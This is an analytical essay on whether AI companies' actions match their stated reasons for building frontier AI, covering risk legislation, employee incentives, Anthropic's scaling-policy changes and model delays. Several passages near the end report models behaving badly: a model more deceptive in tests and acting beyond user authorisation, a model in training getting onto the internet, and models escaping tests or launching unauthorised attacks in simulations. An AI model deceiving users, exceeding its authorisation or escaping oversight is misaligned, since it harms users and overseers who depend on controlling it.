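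Other bills would regulate AI without banning superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. But Congress Docket notes that the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, so the bill would miss them unless Congress approved a different definition. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, outlines a draft of another bill that would define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in law, which could give AI something like the limits for aircraft and reactors.

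### What developers can reply

Developers and their defenders can reply that stopping development also harms people who never chose it, including patients who would die waiting for a cure. Decker adds that people who object to endangering others can hardly avoid hypocrisy, because so many ordinary activities put others at risk. This charge is weak, since someone can drive to work and consistently object to a 10% chance of extinction. The harm to patients is a stronger argument, because even people who think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them should give great weight to millions of preventable deaths. Those deaths are a good reason to give seriously ill people a say in any ban, but they don't entitle a company to decide for everyone else.

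A company might also argue that it adds no risk if its rivals would build the technology anyway. If its presence lowers the total risk, people have much less reason to object, just as nobody needs permission to steer a runaway lorry away from a crowd. But the company has to show that it is making people safer, and outsiders cannot yet compare developers well enough to check that claim.

Another reply is that elected governments permit the work. This has some force because democracies often accept risks on behalf of citizens who disagree, for instance when they license a nuclear plant. But Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax, so he has not knowingly accepted a 10% risk of extinction for the sake of the benefits. Data centres were prominent in the 2026 midterm campaigns, but that falls short of the informed vote on AI risk that Häggström wants. People outside the US could not vote at all,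 even though extinction would kill them too.

The companies can also say they have asked for regulation. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would slow frontier development, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on the day the lawmakers presented their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Earlier that month, Sanders's office had complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to pause if AI became too dangerous (*Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, MeriTalk, 2026). That complaint is harder to make about Anthropic now that it has postponed its next flagship model.

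Asking for rules is much better than lobbying against them, but it doesn't give a company permission to impose the risk. If the taxi driver asked the passengers and then accelerated before they could answer, the jump would still be unacceptable. A company that fears losing ground to careless rivals could still publish its estimate of the extinction risk before training each new model, so that voters and governments know what they are being asked to accept. As things stand, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether to start pretraining its next flagship model.

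## Whether developers act on the reasons they give

Someone who works at an AI company would bear about one eight-billionth of the harm from extinction, but may earn a fortune by helping to build the technology that could cause it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains how a person who would hate to see humanity die out can still take part.

In one of its examples, a person must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that will threaten humanity's existence. Calling the project off would badly damage their career, and they value humanity's future less than ten times as much as that career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career, so they go ahead. If calling it off would end their career, they would do so only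 if they valued humanity's future more than 100 times as much as their career.

Fear of rivals makes stopping look even less worthwhile. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping prevents only a tenth of the risk. To justify stopping, the person would then have to value humanity's future at more than 1,000 careers.

The imbalance is even greater for someone who thinks only of themselves. If an engineer's resignation lowered the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save an expected 80,000 lives. But it would lower the engineer's own chance of dying by only one in 100,000, which is worth $100 to someone who values their own life at $10 million.

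### Money and status

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each before trading began on 19 November 2026. At that price, employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual stakes vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates from a model that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people hold more than $100 million. Another firm, Sacra, used a model that counts only shares people already fully own, and estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Anthropic's own filing shows that holders of stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

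Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company's annual results, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that, according to Hill's chief executive, very few people had left Anthropic and staff understood what they could give up by leaving. The low turnover could be due to this financial incentive, belief in the work, or both.

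Giving the money away would not remove the incentive. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and that Anthropic will add three shares for every one they pledge. Someone who plans to spend the money on AI safety research therefore also has more to spend if the share price rises.

Coxon had much less to lose than his longest-serving colleagues. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested, Axios reported. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, so money doesn't explain what he said. He also left the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That meant giving up the kind of secure, high-status job that an Anthropic employee had told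 Carlsmith's readers was a stronger pressure than shares. But he gained another kind of status when his resignation post drew more than 115 million views.

Anthropic is also under financial pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and it needs new models to pay that bill. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors new models drive its revenue, and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Its leaders would find it harder to blame shareholders, because outside investors cannot outvote the founders on ordinary matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of those votes.

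None of this makes the arguments for building false, but it is a reason to check the premises that developers assess themselves. Outsiders can estimate how far China is behind or how many people die each year, but they mostly have to take a company's word that its precautions are adequate, that its rivals are worse and that it would stop if the danger became too great.

### What to look for when caution is expensive

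Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company may be sincere, but if raising money counts as reducing risk, almost any profitable decision fits its mission. Decisions that go against the company's own interests are better evidence of its motives. The table shows how a developer would probably behave if each reason were its main one.

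| Main reason for building | Likely behaviour when caution is expensive |
|---|---|
| Less careful rivals | Slows down when it has a lead, keeps going when it doesn't |
| China | Turns away Chinese customers, accepts delays shorter than the American lead |
| Learning by building | Finds the cause of a failure before training a stronger model |
| Influence on others | Keeps expensive promises and lets outsiders check them |
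| Cures | Puts computing power into medicine, resists delays that add little safety |
| Future generations | Supports delays of years if they make AI safer |
| Profit | Is careful only where carelessness would hurt the business |

The most useful evidence comes from cases where caution was bad for business, because even a company that cares only about profit will fix a model that misleads customers and keep building AI when a rival catches up.

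### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The company promised to withhold any model that tests showed was too risky until adequate protections were in place. OpenAI and other companies later published similar policies.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's reason was the replacement argument, that a developer pausing alone could leave "a world that is less safe". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company now commits to making a strong case for a model's safety only while the company is in the lead. If its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises at least to match them. The policy doesn't cover the situation Mowshowitz considers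 most likely, in which a close competitor is less careful. He presumes that Anthropic would then carry on.

Anyone can verify this change by comparing the two documents. Anthropic lost some trust by making it, but also escaped a promise that might have become extremely expensive to keep. Mowshowitz says that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that its purpose was to bind the company. He also objects that Anthropic no longer commits to remaining able to pause in practice. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thinks that if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

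Anthropic had also changed an earlier promise before it took effect. In 2023 the company committed to define its fourth level of safety requirements before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced the original policy, and that the company had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Anthropic had also promised detailed tests for early warning signs but had not published them.

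A developer that sincerely feared careless rivals would have good reason to drop a promise to pause even if they didn't. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and a pause seemed far off. By February 2026, the company thought AI might automate much of its research as early as 2027. A company that simply wanted to avoid the cost of pausing would also have changed its policy around then.

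The new policy has some advantages. Anthropic has to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. It is also better for a company to admit that it would continue than to make a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

### Four months without selling Mythos

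The best evidence that Anthropic will give up an advantage comes from its handling of Mythos. The company had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but didn't release one to the public until June, when it judged its safeguards against hacking ready. In between, it gave access only to selected partners. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead because of the delay.

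Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine things Anthropic had done to get ahead. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), these included ordering $500 billion worth of computing power, setting up a team to design its own chips and quietly changing its safety promises. Calvin thought that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed. Amodei replied with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money or slowed it down. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the refusal to serve companies under Chinese control and the Mythos delay.

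Outsiders could partly check Amodei's account. From 7 April they knew that Anthropic had a powerful model it was not selling to the public, but the February date comes from the company. They also had limited ways to check how dangerous the model was. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was taking Anthropic's word for it. He thought this was reasonable because the company had demonstrated many real bugs and the biggest technology and security firms had agreed to help, so a false claim would soon have backfired.

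R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power also influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools, and its website had been down for more than 1% of the previous 90 days. If the company couldn't have served many Mythos customers anyway, it gave up less by withholding the model than Amodei suggests. An irresponsible release could also have ruined the business, since attackers would have used the model to break into its customers' systems.

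Even so, four months is a long time to keep a leading model off the market, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have tried to release it sooner. Delaying release is how a developer worried about careless rivals should use a lead. However, the delay applied to public release, and a company can keep using a model for its own research while customers wait.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

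Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks affected research more directly. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no security incident had prompted it. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

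According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. But some of the work done during the delay also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, which a company unconcerned about extinction risk would also want.

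The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives outsiders some assurance that the delay was real, but none about the quality of the safety work.

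Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because Anthropic was being added to stock indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares.

The company kept releasing other models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI over the summer and regained the lead with Opus 5.5. Either fear of a less careful rival or a wish to win back customers would explain that release. Anthropic has since held back some newer models while it improves its safeguards against misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly", but he gave no figure.

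Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is harder to check. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider is explicitly required to check compliance or publish a record of how the company used the model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and writes in the same essay that nobody should fully trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with such a rule if Anthropic gave them the records.

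### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's clearest sacrifice came on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said there was a trade-off. Training had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI also had to stop it from pressing on without permission.

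OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, though it didn't say how much revenue it expected to lose. The loss was probably limited, since Mowshowitz was already expecting the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, when he read Anthropic's prospectus about a month later. The cancellation was public, but the reasons for it came from OpenAI's own tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the published report didn't identify. The UK's AI Security Institute had independently found a related problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

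A company that learns by building should hold a model back when testing reveals a fault, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work.

An incident eight days earlier is a better test, because it involved a model that OpenAI was still training and had not offered to customers. When the model got onto the internet, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. That pause could delay future products, so it fits the argument for learning by building better than the shelved release does. However, OpenAI models had already broken out of tests that summer, and another public failure could have brought regulation or lawsuits.

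### How much goes to safety

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI. The same month, the company reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

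Safety got 6% of research computing power, and other research got about 16 times as much. Doubling safety's share to 12% would cut the computing power for other research by only about 6%, from 94% of the total to 88%. If more computing power would help safety researchers, Anthropic could give them twice as much without slowing its other research much. Their main shortage may be people, which would explain why the company also moved staff. The 100 or more employees joining the dozens it moved first are about 2% of its 5,300 staff.

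Anthropic has not published the share of its staff who work on safety, and Wang and Soni report that its prospectus didn't disclose its spending on safety research. One week's figure can't show whether the share is rising or falling. But Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that critics can use against it, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. It writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the figures to change if companies slowed down together. That is consistent with fear of rivals, though a company that spends too little on safety can always blame its competitors.

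### Which reasons fit the record

Anthropic has acted much as a company that feared careless rivals would. It gave up time when it was ahead, and it dropped a promise that would have bound it even when it was behind. But a company that mainly wanted to stay competitive might have done much the same, apart from keeping Mythos off the market for so long. To tell the two motives apart, outsiders would need to see what Anthropic did with a lead large enough to use for safety without losing its place.

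Turning away Chinese-controlled customers fits a concern about China, because it costs revenue. The delays are weaker evidence about this concern, because all of them were shorter than the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks American models usually have over Chinese ones. Developers' actions also fit the case for learning by building, particularly OpenAI's decision to halt training after its model got out.

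The hope of influencing others fits Anthropic's conduct less well. The company published unflattering figures and gave outside evaluators access, but it abandoned its best-known promise before it had to sacrifice much to keep it. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

This record doesn't show whether developers are building AI mainly to find cures. None of them had to choose between higher profits and faster medical progress, and their decisions don't show how much computing power they would give up for medicine. Delays of weeks or months also don't show whether a company would accept the years of delay that concern for future generations might justify.

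Anthropic's most important promise, to stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely, is also untested. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. Before training its next model, Anthropic could make the promise easier to judge by publishing which test results would make it stop and who outside the company would check them.
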